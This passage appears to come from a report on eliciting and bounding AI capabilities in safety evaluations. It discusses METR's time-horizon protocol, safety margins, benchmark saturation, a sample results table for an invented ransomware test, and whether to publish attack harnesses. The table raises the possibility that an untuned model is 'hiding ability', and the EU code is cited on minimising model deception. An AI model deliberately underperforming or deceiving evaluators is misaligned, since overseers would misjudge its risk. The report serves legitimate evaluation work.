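Measurement error needs a separate allowance. Under METR's protocol, a developer that wants 95% confidence compares the whole confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer either reruns all the tasks or treats the model as over the threshold. In the example, a model measured at 3 hours with an interval from 1.5 to 6 would count as over the threshold. A developer that repeats the test also has to correct for stopping early, because it could otherwise stop at the first interval that falls below the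 threshold by luck.

Some errors don't show up in the interval. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times that METR uses to grade its tasks. Changing how the analysis treats these times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than a comparison between one model's horizon and a fixed limit. Allowing for an error of that size would lower a 4-hour limit to 1.7 hours.

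In 2024, METR suggested, as a very cautious limit, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold scale-up. Frontier models passed one hour in 2025 on METR's later measure, which it calculates differently, so the limit no longer helps in assessing them.

### Early estimates of the margin

METR's 2024 study of post-training enhancements tried to measure how large a margin should be by running agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. In the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training and 30% after. METR puts this gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own prompts, tools and method of choosing actions added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

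METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a dramatic difference once a developer has trained a model well for agent work. Its estimate of the gain from the developer's training may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4. Its estimate of the gain from outsiders' work may be too low, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and left out several obvious techniques.

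Davidson and colleagues expressed such gains in training compute. If a model trained with compute C matches, with the help of an enhancement, an unaided model trained with C′, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, a small model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the tools helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in compute. Most of the enhancements surveyed were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Many of these figures are minimums, and most apply to narrow subjects, so "5 to 20 times" is not an upper limit or a measure of general ability. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protections starting below the capability level that developers currently consider hazardous.

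Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold that allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. They also forecast later models' scores, using release dates to predict ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then using those ratings to predict benchmark scores. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. They expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low. On those forecasts, a tester with a simple scaffold would notice an ability nearly two years later than a tester with high elicitation.

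The gap turned out much smaller than the predicted 33 points. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored only about 4 points higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent. The comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold from mini-SWE-agent. They had warned that reasoning models might invalidate their forecasts.

Developers now do most of the training for agent work before release, so the model that testers receive usually already includes the largest gain in METR's study. For ordinary coding in a decent scaffold, a margin of a few points may be enough. Elsewhere it could be far too small, since the memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 and the token budgets in AISI's cyber tests both made much larger differences. METR also suspected in 2024 that dangerous abilities had more room for easy improvement, because developers had put less work into training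 them.

Therefore, no single figure from these studies suits every test. A tester can get a better one from their own test by recording how much each week of harness work added to the score and whether the score was still rising at the highest budget.

### When no test is hard enough

A safety margin is useful only if the tester can put an upper limit on what the model can do. METR could not do this for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and said it would need more hard, ready-to-run tasks. METR reports that the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. These weaknesses make it less likely that Mythos 5 could run long projects alone, but better instructions might have corrected some of the errors.

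Harder tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, a METR researcher warned that colleagues might struggle to build software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

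By November, METR had added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimated would take people far longer than its original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues reported that even with these additions, abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Work that depends on judgment is especially hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

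If a test can't set an upper limit, the tester can still report what the model did, but should state that the model's limit is unknown. Under METR's protocol, the developer should then treat the model as over the threshold. The developer can still argue that the model is safe to release, but has to base that argument on safeguards or other evidence.

### A model results statement

Suppose a tester has finished the ransom-gang test on an unreleased model, Model X. The statement below uses invented numbers.

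| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | With Model X and $500 per attempt, the gang described in the specification has less than a 10% chance of reaching the file servers of a network like those tested. This claim expires in three months, or sooner if a clearly better public agent appears. |
| Result | The first ten attempts failed. After a second engineer had worked on the harness, another 30 failed, ten on each of three new networks. No run got past step 9 of 12. |
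| Model | The final version, with no refusal training or filters, at maximum reasoning effort. |
| Harness | A public coding agent (version and date given), with a command line, Python, saved documentation, common intrusion software, compaction and up to five human hints. |
| Budget curve | In the last 30 runs, the agent completed an average of 5.1 steps for $125, 6.0 for $250 and 6.9 for $500. Progress had not levelled off. |
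| Uncertainty | The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 9.5% across the three networks and 26% on any one of them. |
| Failed improvements | The first engineer tried nine versions in two weeks. A planner and a separate checking agent did not help on the practice networks. The second engineer spent a week on those networks without a measurable gain. |
| Comparison with the gang | Both engineers build agents professionally. Nobody in the gang has built one. |
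| Checks | A known solution works on every network. A reviewer read all 40 transcripts and found no failure caused by the harness. |
| Safety margin | The developer considers a 20% success rate dangerous and acts at 10%. The upper limit is only just below that. |
| Remaining doubts | Nobody fine-tuned the model, so it could be hiding ability. The networks had no security staff. A group with more money might get further. |

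The claim is about a single attempt because the evidence would not support a broader one. If the true success rate were 9.5% and the gang attacked 20 such companies, it would have an 86% chance of breaking into at least one. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one break-in across 20 companies is below 5%, the tester would need almost 1,170 failures in a row, at a cost of up to $585,000. The record of steps completed provides cheaper evidence, since an agent that never gets past step 9 is further from success than one that keeps failing at step 12.

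The statement should also tell readers if the developer has withheld evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Whether to publish the harness

Publishing the harness lets other teams rerun the test, look for faults and try to raise the score. This matters most for a claim that a model fails a task, because METR judges whether elicitation was adequate by whether another team could quickly do better.

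But a strong harness also helps attackers, and AI companies can use it to make their agents more capable. Davidson and colleagues point out that such improvements are hard to govern because many groups can afford to develop them. An evaluator therefore risks giving false reassurance with a weak harness, or spreading the ability it is trying to measure by publishing a strong one.

The decision should depend on how much the harness adds to what attackers already have. For attackers of type a, this is

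cₐ(m) with the harness public − cₐ(m) without it.

Publishing a general coding scaffold probably gives attackers almost no extra help, because METR's own scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which anyone can use. A harness with tested attack prompts, exploit tools or laboratory instructions could help them much more. In that case, the tester can give the code to a government institute or another evaluator and publish only the settings and results. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, a short string that changes if anyone edits the files, so that later reviewers can check they have the original.

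Keeping an attack harness secret mainly delays others in building their own. Lehmann and Vahdati's models wrote working game harnesses for about $50 each, and models may soon be able to write attack harnesses at a similar cost. Once public agents match the private harness, there is little reason to withhold it.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

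Besides requiring state-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely attackers, the code asks signatories to minimise deception by the model and to suit the elicitation to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also tells companies to consider the software that others may build around the model (the harness) and the computing power available when it runs (the budget). Quick checks during development can fall short of the code's full testing standards, but companies have to complete a full risk assessment before release. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far.

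METR's (2025) framework outline, which is based on the code, includes "appropriate safety margins" but does not specify their size. "State of the art" is also open to interpretation, so a company and the Commission could disagree about whether two weeks of harness work was enough.

CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST. The United States also belongs to the International Network that published joint guidance on elicitation, but that guidance is voluntary for American companies.
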